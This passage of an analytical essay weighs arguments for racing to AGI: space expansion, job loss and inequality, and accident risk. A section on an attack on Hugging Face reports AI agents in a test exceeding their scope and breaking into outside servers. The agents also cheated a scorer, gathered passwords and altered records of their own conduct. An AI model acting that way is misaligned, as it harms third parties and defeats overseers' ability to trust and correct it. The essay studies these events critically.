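The view has its own well-known difficulty. Almost anything we do changes who meets whom and when they conceive, so our choices affect which people will exist two centuries from now, in nearly every case. Taken strictly, the view implies that we wrong nobody by burying waste that poisons those people, since they would not otherwise have existed, and few people accept that implication.

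Discounting the future is another way to resist Bostrom's conclusion. If each year counts for 1% less than the one before, even an endless future is worth only about 100 times its first year. A ten-year delay then loses about 9.5% of the total, and rushing would be justified even if it added nine percentage points of risk. But at that rate, a death a thousand years from now counts about 1/20,000 as much as a death today. Economists have good reasons to discount money, which people can invest, but most philosophers see no reason why a person's suffering should matter less because it happens later.

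Others doubt that filling space with people or machines would be good at all. Bostrom calls it a modest assumption that the new lives would be worth living, since most lives today seem to be. That is reasonable for people much like us, but nobody knows whether simulated people would feel anything. If they could suffer, a cruel or careless civilisation could create suffering on the same vast scale. Ord also warns that a civilisation's values might drift over such long periods until something very different had taken its place.

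These doubts make haste less attractive. Replicators that were already copying themselves in hundreds of millions of galaxies would be very hard to stop. People who aren't sure that expansion is a good idea can think about it for another thousand years and lose about one galaxy in five million.

### Deudney's objection and survival through dispersal

In *Dark Skies* (2020), the political scientist Daniel Deudney argues that space colonies would make human extinction more likely. Law & Liberty's *Should We Boldly Go?* stresses that he sees value in other kinds of space exploration. He objects mainly to colonies and military uses. Nuclear missiles travel through space to reach their targets, and he thinks this has made a catastrophic war more likely.

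Deudney expects colonies to make the problem worse. People on distant worlds might feel little for one another, and could eventually become different species. Equipment that can deflect an asteroid from the Earth might also be used to aim one at it. Fear of such attacks could weaken arms treaties and lead to a totalitarian world government. The Genetic Literacy Project's *Viewpoint* (2018), an excerpt from an essay inspired by Deudney's work, likewise predicts that colonies would develop their own cultures, languages and governments, and that the risk of annihilation could rise.

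Al Globus, who advocates space settlement, responds to Deudney in The Space Review's *Not so dark skies*, arguing that asteroids make poor weapons. Their orbits are predictable, so an attacker might wait centuries for one to pass near the right target, and defenders who track asteroids would notice a change of course long before impact. Nuclear warheads are easier to aim and to hide. Globus also objects that Deudney never quantifies anything or compares the dangers he describes with those of staying on Earth. The review *Dark Skies* (2023) adds that Deudney says little about research on the causes of war, and that deaths in war have fallen as technology has advanced, perhaps because richer people have more to lose.

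Globus is persuasive about asteroids, but interstellar probes could be much more powerful weapons. One of Armstrong and Sandberg's 15-ton fusion probes would carry dozens of times the energy of all the world's nuclear weapons, and would arrive only shortly after the light that gave warning of it. Armstrong and Sandberg also suggest that civilisations might rush to occupy the universe mainly to stop others from doing so first, the kind of rivalry Deudney fears. And a government on Earth could hardly negotiate with a colony 100 light years away, because each reply would take 200 years.

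The expansionists' best answer is that spreading beyond Earth would help humanity survive. A large asteroid, a supervolcano or a nuclear war could kill everyone on Earth, but settlements elsewhere would survive and could repopulate it. This works only if the settlements can make their own food, medicines and computer chips without help, which may take centuries. Until then, a well-stocked refuge on Earth would be much cheaper. Even after an asteroid strike, Earth would still have water and, unlike Mars, breathable air.

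Globus reports that Deudney wants to delay colonies for at least several centuries. A delay of 500 years would put one ten-millionth of the reachable galaxies out of reach. The loss could be far greater if a disaster struck the Earth in the meantime and independent colonies would have saved humanity. The dispute therefore depends on whether colonies would prevent more disasters than they caused, and neither Globus nor Deudney has good evidence on that.

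Dispersal offers much less protection against a hostile AI. Software can travel over the radio links that settlements would use to talk to each other, and machines cope with a vacuum far better than people do. Both points weaken Globus's suggestion that even an advanced superintelligence might have difficulty crossing the vacuum between settlements. An AI seeking more material and energy would also have a reason to follow people to other planets. According to *Summary of and thoughts on Dark Skies by Daniel Deudney*, Deudney thinks colonies would add to the danger because Earth couldn't stop a distant one from building its own unfriendly AI.

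A settlement might escape an uncontrolled AGI if it left early enough and fast enough that nothing could catch it before the expansion of the universe put it out of reach. But techno-optimists expect AGI to arrive first and build the ships, so no such settlement would exist when people first found out whether they could control AGI.

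## Who would receive the gains

Premise 2 is that the goods AI produces would reach most people. Andreessen defends it with one argument about jobs and another about who profits from new products. Both arguments fit the last two centuries fairly well, but they depend on employers continuing to need people, which AGI would put in doubt.

### Why machines have not caused mass unemployment

In his a16z essay, Andreessen accuses people who fear automation of the lump-of-labour fallacy, the belief that an economy has a fixed amount of work, so any job a machine takes is gone for good. He argues that a machine which makes a product with fewer workers also lowers its price. Customers spend what they save on other things, companies hire people to make those things, and the displaced workers find jobs there. In his view, wages rise too, because workers with better tools produce more, and an employer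 who won't pay them for it will lose them to one who will.

His evidence is that commentators predicted mass unemployment from outsourcing in the 2000s and from automation in the 2010s, yet by late 2019 the world had more jobs at higher wages than ever. He could have added farming, which employed about 40% of American workers in 1900 and employs less than 2% now.

But the farm workers' children moved into factories and offices because machines couldn't do the work there. New spending creates jobs only if people can do the work better or more cheaply than machines. A family that saves $1,000 a year on groceries might spend it on tutoring, but a human tutor gains nothing if the family chooses an AI tutor.

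Andreessen considers the case in which machines replace all existing labour. He writes that entrepreneurs would then invent new industries and "employ as many people and AI as they could", but he doesn't explain why they would hire the people. If AI took the new jobs as well, he expects the cycle to repeat, but an AGI could do most new jobs as soon as they appeared. Someone can believe that the amount of work is unlimited, which avoids the fallacy, and still expect machines to do nearly all of it.

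### How a machine's price limits a wage

Suppose a bookkeeper earns $30 an hour, and an AI system learns to do an hour of her work for $3. Clients who don't mind which of them does the work will no longer pay her more than $3 an hour. Retraining would help her only if she could find work that AI does badly or expensively, and AGI would leave little such work.

Lower prices would make up for part of her loss. Say she used to spend $1,000 a month on rent and $2,000 on everything else, which took 100 hours of work. If AI cuts the price of everything else to a tenth, it now costs her $200. But rent pays largely for location, so suppose it stays at $1,000. Her monthly budget is then $1,200, and at $3 an hour she needs

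1,200 / 3 = 400

hours to earn it. She would be as well off as before only if her rent had also fallen tenfold.

Economists often reply with the principle of comparative advantage, which David Ricardo set out in 1817. The economics writer Noah Smith used it in 2024 to argue that people could keep well-paid jobs even if AI did everything better than they did. Suppose an AI system can do either ten sets of accounts or $1,000 worth of research in an hour. Its owner then gives up $100 worth of research for each set of accounts it does. A person who takes an hour to do one set could therefore charge up to $100 for it, even though the AI is ten times as fast.

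Smith's argument works only while AI systems are scarce. If the owner can rent a second system for $30 an hour, six minutes of its time cost $3, and the bookkeeper must again compete with that price. The argument therefore depends on a lasting shortage of computing power. Computing power is scarce now, but if its price keeps halving every two and a half years, the $3 will fall to about 19 cents in a decade.

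Comparative advantage guarantees that people could always do something useful, but not that they could live on the pay. America had about 26 million horses and mules in 1915 and about 3 million in 1960. Farmers could still have found work for more of these animals, but little of it would have been worth the cost of feeding them. People are in a better position than horses because some customers prefer human workers to machines, and because people can vote and own property.

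### Selling to everyone

Andreessen's other argument is a reply to Karl Marx, who thought that the owners of machines would take all the wealth. Andreessen says that owners get richest by selling to as many people as possible. Tesla used the money from an expensive sports car to develop cheaper ones, and Musk became the richest man in the world by selling them widely. Electricity, radio and mobile phones also spread to the mass market, and companies were already giving away good chatbots in 2023. He concludes that customers would get most of the value of AI.

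In the manifesto he adds that, according to the economist William Nordhaus, the creators of a technology capture only about 2% of the value it creates. The manifesto gives no reference, as the website AI for Less Suffering points out, but the estimate comes from a 2004 paper by Nordhaus on American businesses outside farming between 1948 and 2001. An innovator who finds a cheaper way to make something can at first charge the old price and keep the savings as profit, until rivals copy the method and force the price down. Nordhaus compared productivity growth with the extra profits that companies earned from it, and concluded that innovators had kept about 2.2% of the total benefit.

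Competition explains why the figure is so low. Several companies now sell AI systems of similar quality, and if that continues they may keep even less than 2%. A company that reached AGI well before its rivals might keep far more. It could also use the AGI itself to design drugs or trade shares and keep the profits without selling access to anyone, whereas a car maker earns nothing from cars it doesn't sell.

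Nordhaus also counted only profits above the ordinary return on capital. The ordinary return, which is much larger, goes to everyone who owns shares, buildings or equipment. Capital has historically received between 20% and 40% of income in rich countries, so owners as a group did very well even while innovators kept only 2% of the benefits of their inventions. The 2% figure therefore can't be used to predict how an economy without workers would divide its income.

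Using a product doesn't give someone a share of the income it yields. The bookkeeper may use the same free chatbot as a billionaire, but she can't pay her rent with it. Andreessen has a good argument that she would get the chatbot, but his argument that she would also have money to spend relies on her still having a job.

### Models of an economy without workers

The French economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that inequality tends to grow because the rich save more than other people and earn higher returns. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argue that he was wrong about the past but will probably be right about the future. A third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands, so when the rich accumulated more equipment, each piece earned less and the workers who could operate it earned more. If robots didn't need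 workers, their owners could keep adding more without a labour shortage lowering returns and raising wages, and capital's share of income would rise towards 100%.

How unequal incomes became would then depend on who owned the capital. Economists often measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. Trammell and Patel give these figures:

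| | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|
| American incomes | 0.42 |
| Most unequal national incomes on record (South Africa, 2014) | 0.63 |
| American wealth | 0.75 |
| American holdings of publicly traded shares | Well over 0.9 |

If everyone's wealth consisted of the same mix of assets, American incomes would become about as unequal as American wealth is now. But about a quarter of Americans have no wealth at all, and 42% owned no shares in 2022. The poorer half of the population has about half its wealth in housing, and an ordinary house contributes nothing to automated production. Ordinary savers also can't easily buy into the young companies that may grow fastest, and private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19% today.

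Small differences in returns would produce large differences in wealth in such an economy. If rich investors earned 30% a year, everyone else earned 25%, and both groups reinvested all their returns, the ratio of the rich investors' wealth to everyone else's would grow about sevenfold in 50 years.

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, models how wages might change as machines take over human tasks, assuming that the least complex tasks are automated first. Workers who lose their tasks move into the remaining ones, which pushes wages down. Investment in more machines pushes wages up by making the remaining human work more valuable. Wages can rise forever if there are always enough harder tasks left for people. If human abilities have a limit and machines reach it, wages collapse, though they can start falling earlier if automation outpaces investment.

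The bottleneck calculation supports the same conclusion. If half of all tasks became free, output could quadruple, and nearly all the income would go to people doing the other half. Workers could earn very high incomes until machines could do the last few tasks.

Moll, Rachel and Restrepo (2021) show in *Uneven Growth* that automation can raise the returns to wealth while wages at the bottom stagnate, well before full automation. In *Income and inequality under asymptotically full automation*, Bond and Kremens (2023) derive a condition under which owners of capital receive all national income as automation approaches 100%, so this outcome is possible but not guaranteed.

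Trammell and Patel's essay drew several replies. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, Albrecht (2026) complained of losing track of the essay's parts, which include how easily machines replace workers, how fast equipment wears out and who really pays a tax. He separated the claim that labour's share of income would fall to zero from the claim that only a global tax on capital could then contain inequality.

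Labour's share of income can fall while total wages rise. If the share fell from 60% to 1% while output grew a hundredfold, total wages would still rise by two-thirds. Workers would be much poorer relative to owners but richer than they are today. But if machines could do the same work cheaply enough, wages would fall however large the economy became.

In *Dos Capital*, Mowshowitz objected that economists' debates about AI often depend on unstated assumptions, such as that people would still own the machines and courts would still enforce their ownership. A misaligned superintelligence might ignore both property rights and the courts, and its owners would then lose their wealth along with everyone else.

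### What has happened to young workers

The most detailed evidence so far comes from payroll records. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses data from ADP, which runs payrolls for American companies. It follows the same companies from January 2021 to June 2026, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month, and sorts occupations into five groups by how exposed their tasks are to language models.

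They found no widespread loss of jobs. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment at these companies grew by about 6%, and by about 4% in the most exposed group. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Since

0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81,

young people's employment in exposed jobs was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest. Older workers showed no comparable gap.

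This gap arose because companies hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more of them, and base salaries barely changed. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people mostly use Anthropic's model to do tasks for them. Employment was flat or rising in occupations where people mostly use it to help them do the tasks themselves. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors suggest that AI may replace textbook knowledge, which is most of what a beginner has, more easily than it replaces experience.

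They also warn that they haven't shown AI to be the cause. Employment of young workers fell by 18 percentage points in the most exposed group compared with the least exposed, but the difference shrank to 9 points when they adjusted for the share of college graduates in each occupation. That adjustment could remove part of AI's own effect if AI is best at what colleges teach. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was about 13 points in the payroll data but only 2 points in a national survey, which is small enough to be due to chance.

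Remote work is the main rival explanation. Beginners learn a lot from colleagues sitting near them, so a company whose staff work from home may prefer to hire people who already know the job. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, examined 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. Jobs that people can do from home are often ones that AI can help with, so Lambert and Schindler estimated the two effects together. The remote-work effect remained, but the AI effect shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero.

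The timing helps their case, because the relative fall in junior hiring began in early 2022, several months before ChatGPT, according to Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*. Fortune (2026) reports Federal Reserve research that attributes up to 64% of the rise in youth unemployment since the pandemic to remote work. In March 2026, 5.6% of recent graduates were unemployed, compared with 4.2% of the whole workforce. For most of the past few decades, recent graduates had the lower rate.

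Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this explanation in their own data. Adjusting for remote work reduced the difference only from 18 points to 15, and they found a similar pattern in exposed jobs that people can't do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist. They think the two studies disagree because Lambert and Schindler relied on professional social-media profiles and job advertisements. Payroll records are a more reliable count of who has a job, but the ones Brynjolfsson and colleagues used come mostly from large American firms, while Lambert and Schindler's study covers four countries. Remote work and AI may both have contributed. If remote work turned office jobs into standard written tasks, as Forked Lightning argues, it made them easier to hand to AI.

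Brookings describes research on AI and jobs as still at an early stage. Even if researchers knew exactly how AI had affected jobs over the last four years, they couldn't be sure what AGI would do to wages, because the workers in these studies all compete with AI that still needs people. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages can rise for years before they collapse, so good pay today doesn't rule out a collapse. A shortage of entry-level jobs doesn't show that a collapse is coming either, since companies may still find new work for beginners.

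### Countries with little capital

AGI could do more harm to countries that depend on selling labour than to others. Clothing makes up about four-fifths of Bangladesh's exports, and call centres and other outsourced office work employ well over a million people in the Philippines. Foreign companies buy from these countries because wages there are low. If AI systems or robots could do the work for less at home, these companies would have little reason to buy abroad.

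Trammell and Patel expect this to slow or end poor countries' catch-up with rich ones. A poor country can grow quickly by importing existing equipment and methods, because these make its underused workers much more productive. They say this has helped the poorest countries grow faster than the richest for about 75 years, although many economists think consistent catch-up began only in the 1990s. If production no longer depended on workers, each country's income would depend mainly on the capital it started with.

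Natural resources would help a few countries. The Gulf states are attracting data centres because of their oil, not their workers. But natural resources account for only about 5% of world income, and foreigners own many of the resources in poor countries, including about half of South Africa's.

People in poor countries would still gain as users. A free AI doctor could do more for a village without a clinic than for a suburb of Boston, so AI could narrow differences in health or schooling while widening differences in income. The villagers might still be unable to afford medicine. Unemployed Americans could vote for a share of American AI companies' profits, but Bangladeshis can't vote in American elections. In 2024, the United States gave about 0.2% of its national income in foreign aid, and it has since made large cuts.

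### Governments that no longer need their citizens

Any plan to redistribute the gains needs a government willing to carry it out. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and others, argues that governments serve their citizens partly because they depend on those citizens. They need workers to pay taxes, officials to carry out orders and soldiers to fight, and all of these people can refuse. If AI companies paid most of the taxes and machines did the work of officials and soldiers, a government would lose much less by ignoring its people. This could happen without anyone planning it or seizing power, as each ministry or company replaced people with cheaper AI, and citizens might find out how much influence they had lost only when they tried to use it.

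States that live on oil revenue offer a partial comparison. Many of their rulers tax people lightly and allow them little say in government. But Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it put much of the money into a public fund. This suggests that the institutions a country has when the wealth arrives matter a great deal.

Pensioners are another reason for some optimism, since they have a lot of political influence in most democracies without doing paid work. But governments still need workers to fund their pensions, and most of those workers expect to draw pensions themselves.

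Trammell and Patel think that democracy could survive full automation. They argue that power can come from being able to destroy things as well as from being needed to produce them, and that the ability to destroy may be widely shared. They note that physical fitness used to be a by-product of work, and that when work became sedentary, people began going to the gym. They hope that people can find a similar substitute for the leverage that workers have now. The comparison is encouraging, but they don't describe the substitute in any detail. They mention a worker who blackmails the rich by threatening to release a virus, but a society in which everyone could do that would be unlikely to survive for long.

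They make a better point about how redistribution affects incentives. Governments now limit taxes partly so that people will keep working hard and starting businesses. If machines did both, that reason for low taxes would mostly disappear.

### Basic income, public shares and taxes on capital

Andreessen opposes the best-known remedy, a universal basic income, which would pay everyone regularly whether or not they work. In the manifesto, he writes that it would turn people into "zoo animals to be farmed by the state". His opposition fits his belief that jobs won't run out, but it leaves him with no plan if they do.

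A basic income of $1,000 a month for about 265 million American adults would cost roughly $3.2 trillion a year, or a tenth of national output. If AI quadrupled output, the same payment would take less than 3% of output. Altman helped fund a trial in which 1,000 people on low incomes received $1,000 a month for three years and 2,000 others received $50. The first group worked about 1.3 fewer hours a week than the second. That is a drawback while employers need workers, but it would hardly matter once machines did the work. Bond and Kremens also favour a tax-funded basic income if all income goes to capital.

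A legislature can cut a basic income in any budget, and people with no other income would have little bargaining power to prevent it. Giving people shares would be harder to reverse. In 2021, Altman proposed a national fund that would receive 2.5% of the value of large American companies every year, paid in shares, along with a 2.5% tax on private land. The fund would distribute the proceeds to every adult. Alaska has paid its residents a dividend from an oil fund since 1982, usually between $1,000 and $2,000 a year.

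Both remedies need funding. Trammell and Patel want a steep tax on capital, with particularly high rates on large inheritances, because people tend to care less about what they leave behind than about what they can spend themselves. They admit that the tax would slow growth more than it would today, because an automated economy would grow by reinvesting its profits.

Capital can also leave a country that taxes it. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries and sends all his new investment to one when the other raises its tax. At a return of 5% a year, the low-tax country would have twice as much of his capital as the other after about eight years. At 100%, that would take about seven months. Trammell and Patel therefore think the tax would have to be global. Land and other natural resources can't leave, but they earn too little to pay for much redistribution unless their share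 of income rises.

Tax agreements so far suggest that sharing the gains through a global tax would be difficult. More than 130 countries agreed in 2021 to tax large companies' profits at a rate of at least 15%, but in January 2026 they exempted American multinationals from the main parts of the scheme. A country far ahead in AI would have even less reason to join a global tax, and other countries would find it harder to pressure it.

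Actual commitments are small compared with the problem. The American government is putting $1,000 in an investment account for each child born from 2025 to 2028. After 18 years this would be worth about $3,400 at a 7% return, and about $112,000 at 30%, which a boom driven by AGI might provide. That would be a useful sum, but the government puts in nothing for people born before 2025, whose jobs are the ones at risk.

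Musk has predicted a universal high income without committing anyone to pay for it. OpenAI once capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with any excess going to its non-profit parent. When it reorganised in October 2025, it dropped the cap and instead gave the non-profit a stake of about a quarter of the company. The non-profit said it would start by spending $25 billion, mainly on health and on protecting society from the risks of AI. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that he and his Anthropic co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. These could become some of the largest charitable gifts in history, but the donors will decide who benefits, and people who lose their jobs to AI will have no legal claim to the money.

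## Whether faster development is dangerous

Premise 3 is that building AGI in haste adds little danger. Andreessen begins his defence of it, in his June 2023 essay for a16z, by claiming that AI "doesn't want, it doesn't have goals", because it isn't alive, and that it will no more come alive than a toaster will. If he is right, the only danger comes from the people who use AI.

### Goals without feelings

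In the opposing argument, "goal" describes behaviour, so an AI can have one without being alive or feeling anything. A system has a goal if it keeps moving towards a result when circumstances change. If you block a chess program's attack on one side of the board, for example, it finds another, and it will give up a bishop to win a queen. A toaster has no goal in this sense, because it heats for two minutes whether or not there is bread in it.

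Developers give AI agents goals of this kind deliberately. In reinforcement learning, a program attempts a task many times, a scorer rates each attempt, and the training software adjusts the program to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score only approximates what the developers want. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the example of a program that learned to hit the same targets repeatedly in a boat-racing game instead of finishing the race. Engineers call this reward hacking.

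Reward hacking becomes more dangerous as a system becomes more capable. More information, computing power and access to other machines make almost any task easier, and a system can finish almost no task once someone switches it off. A capable agent might therefore break into computers or resist being shut down while pursuing an ordinary goal. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) explains that this could happen even if the people who set the goal intended no harm.

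The psychologist Steven Pinker made the best-known case against fears of an AI catastrophe in *Enlightenment Now* (2018). He argued that intelligence is the ability to find means to an end and doesn't come with any particular end, so people who expect clever machines to seize power are attributing the habits of a competitive ape to them. He also thought that stories about a machine destroying the world while following a trivial order make no sense. In his view, a machine able to outwit humanity would surely understand what its makers meant, and engineers able to build it would surely test it before giving it much power.

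People who worry about misalignment agree with Pinker's first point, that intelligence is separate from goals. This is why they don't expect an intelligent system to have good goals. Pinker's second point assumes that a system that understands an instruction will follow it, but a tax lawyer can know exactly what Parliament intended and still help a client use a loophole. How an AI system uses its understanding depends on what its training rewarded. His point about testing is harder to answer in theory, but there is now some evidence about it.

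### The attack on Hugging Face

Andreessen asked what the testable hypothesis was. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, makes a similar complaint in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, saying that scientific claims need to be falsifiable. Researchers can't test the forecast of extinction as a whole, but they can test a smaller claim on which it depends. The claim is that AI agents trained to get results will sometimes take harmful steps nobody asked for, and will keep doing so as they become more capable. If years of careful testing found no such steps, that would be strong evidence against the forecast.

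In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack on a set of problems called ExploitGym. It ran them with weaker safeguards than its public products, but meant to keep the agents isolated from one another and from the internet. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face that later alarmed Amodei. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI says they obtained limited private data and that its own customers' data was unaffected.

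The agents had a rather petty reason for the attack. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 problems, some of which were impossible, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the problems the agents discussed. The agents soon worked out how to produce correct answers by cheating, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had got them. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked mainly to find out how the scorer worked, while OpenAI puts more emphasis on the search for solutions. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how the agents got their answers, so they gained nothing from the attack.

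The agents' written reasoning bears directly on Pinker's argument. Some of them recognised that Hugging Face lay outside their task and joined the attack anyway. One described the attack as "arguably unauthorized" but noted that it might still achieve the goal. These agents understood well enough what the testers meant. The agents also studied how to alter the records of their own behaviour, and the investigators found small alterations in roughly 7% of the transcripts they checked. This is fairly close to the devious behaviour that Andreessen told Thompson would change his mind, though much less extreme than paying a hitman.

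The investigators spent only six days at OpenAI, which set the dates they could examine and could remove confidential information from their report. They say that any important removal is noted in the report. They had far more material than three people could read, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

### Unintended goals or careless testing

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". In its account, agents trained to solve problems had learned to cheat, persist and collaborate in ways that nobody intended. Both the cheating and unauthorised communication became more common during a training run that contributed to the model most responsible for the incident. OpenAI says the training reinforced the cheating, and it believes the communication began because models had learned to work together in other training. Some agents stopped working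 on their own problems and collected passwords and access for the group, as the argument about useful resources predicts.

But the incident also looks like a badly run test. OpenAI had told the agents to hack, set them impossible problems and weakened their safeguards. A team noticed some of the misbehaviour in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related security problem in early July didn't know how much it mattered. The security consultancy IANS stresses these missed warnings in *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026). Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's report, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved fairly cautiously.

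The breaches that Anthropic disclosed on 30 July fit this second reading better. The Anadolu Agency reported that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during tests that the company had set up wrongly, some as early as April. If testers tell a model to attack a practice target but mistakenly connect it to a real one, the testers are mostly at fault. Meta also said its models had hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios.

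The Hugging Face attack seems to have been a failure of both alignment and security. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that OpenAI itself concluded that alignment had failed as much as security had. Weak isolation explains how the agents could reach Hugging Face, but not why they attacked a company unrelated to their task. Better isolation would have prevented the damage without changing what the agents were inclined to do.

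Later evidence suggests that the tendency wasn't confined to one botched test. According to The Next Web, Britain's AI Security Institute reported in September that an early version of GPT-6 Astra, with its cyber safeguards switched off, carried out an attack nobody had requested in 29.2% of simulated runs. The figure for an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was 6.3%. Two models are too few to establish a trend, and an agent might behave differently if it can tell that it is in a simulation. The same day, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. This is weaker evidence than a published measurement, but a company has little reason to exaggerate a fault that stops it selling its best product.

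The smaller claim has held up well. That should worry anyone who relied on the toaster comparison, but it doesn't show that the forecast of extinction is right. These agents were trying to pass a test, they often got in one another's way, and people stopped them. To kill everyone, a system would have to be far more capable and have a reason to do it, and the defences against it would have to fail repeatedly.

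### Misuse and defence

Andreessen accepts that criminals, terrorists and hostile governments will misuse AI, and AI companies' own assessments of this risk have risen quickly. The 2025 version of OpenAI's safety rules defines two levels of dangerous capability. In cybersecurity, a model is "High" if, for example, it could automate attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, and "Critical" if it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. OpenAI first treated a model as High in February 2026, as a precaution, and declared GPT-6 Astra Critical on 1 September. The version of Astra that OpenAI sells to the public refuses advanced hacking requests.

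In biology, Anthropic wrote in June that its Mythos 5 model, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judged that it had not crossed the company's threshold for helping to create new kinds of chemical or biological weapon. Companies make these judgements about their own products, and their incentives conflict. A frightening capability impresses customers and investors, but declaring that a model has crossed a threshold can oblige a company to delay or restrict sales.

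The best independent evidence on biology is a randomised trial that Hong and colleagues published in February 2026. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience a series of tasks similar to the steps needed to make a virus. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use AI models from mid-2025. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core steps (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, and in a pooled analysis its estimated chance of success on a typical task was 1.4 times the other group's. The 95% interval was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have hindered people slightly or helped them a lot.

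This result is reassuring about novices using 2025 models. It also supports the view of Eric Xing, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University with a doctorate in biology, who told Scripps News that making a pathogen depends on getting the order, temperature and surroundings of each step right, and that most attempts would fail. But so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a doubling of the success rate. Nobody has published a similar trial with the much more capable 2026 models, and results from beginners are weak evidence about trained biologists or governments. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project suggests that a superintelligent system could trick a laboratory worker into doing the work, which would overcome the lack of manual skill but not the other difficulties.

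Andreessen's answer to misuse is to use AI for defence, and the Hugging Face attack gives some support to this view. Information Age's *‘Superhuman’ AI agents are actively stealing your data* reports that safeguards on leading commercial models blocked the company's attempt to analyse the attack, so it turned to an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. A defender studying an attack asks many of the same questions as an attacker, and crude restrictions can stop both. That is a good reason to give trusted defenders fuller access, but less clearly a reason to give everyone the same access.

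The same attack shows how defence can fall behind. The agents found exposed passwords on 10 July and had broad access to Hugging Face's systems by 12 July. OpenAI's monitors raised the alarm on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face announced the break-in. Repairs are often even slower. Verizon's 2025 report on data breaches found that organisations had fully fixed only about 54% of a set of known flaws in equipment that connects them to the internet, and took a median of 32 days to do it. AI can write a repair in minutes, but a hospital, for example, still has to install it without shutting down its scanners.

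The delay is much longer in biology. Moderna designed its Covid vaccine within days of scientists publishing the virus's genome in January 2020, but no Western regulator authorised a Covid vaccine until December. Designing the vaccine faster with AI could have saved very little of that time. Defensive AI is therefore likely to keep pace best in software that the developer can update for everyone at once. Elsewhere, defenders need time to catch up after each jump in capability.

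### What researchers expect

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers about extinction for years. It collected its latest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). It asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10%, up from 5% in 2023, and the mean was 18.3%. Across three versions of the question combined, 51% of researchers gave at least 10%, and 26% at least 25%.

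Behind those averages is enormous disagreement. In the 2023 survey, answers ran from 0% to 100%, as *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) notes. (Its main finding is no second opinion, because language models learn from text that includes the experts' polls.) Individual forecasts also differ in what they assume:

| Who | Estimate | Period and conditions |
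|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Above 10% | Within a decade; risk from present models is low |
| Geoffrey Hinton, Nobel laureate | 10% "not an unreasonable estimate" | Within a decade; he says nobody knows how to estimate it |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly OpenAI and Google DeepMind | About 50% | No period given |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | 70% (reported) | Within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown |

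The four estimates cannot be meaningfully averaged. Hubinger's comes from *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (Common Dreams), Hinton's from *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (International Business Times), and the other two from *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026).

The AI Impacts survey is better evidence than a collection of famous people's opinions, but only about 10% of the people it invited responded. Worried researchers may have been more willing to answer, or less willing because they were tired of the subject. Korzekwa and colleagues found that most groups responded to the 2023 survey at similar rates, but comparing groups can't show whether worried people within each group answered more often. Who chooses to take part can greatly affect the results. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After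 a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard event on AI risk gave an average estimate of the risk of 50.5% beforehand. On the other hand, AI Impacts thinks its sample contains too few researchers from the leading companies, which now publish less.

The wording of the questions also matters. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected to how the 2023 survey framed its questions about extinction. In the newest results, researchers gave 2042 as the year by which machines would have an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2098 when asked about automating every occupation. People who give such different answers to such similar questions probably don't have precise views about extinction either. Their answers are good evidence that many researchers take the danger seriously, but little help in judging whether it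 is 3% or 30%.

### What speed itself changes

None of these numbers measures Δ*p*, the danger that haste adds. A researcher who gives a 10% chance of catastrophe might think the risk would be 10% at any speed, or that a slower pace would cut it to 2%. In the first case Δ*p* is zero, and in the second it is eight percentage points.

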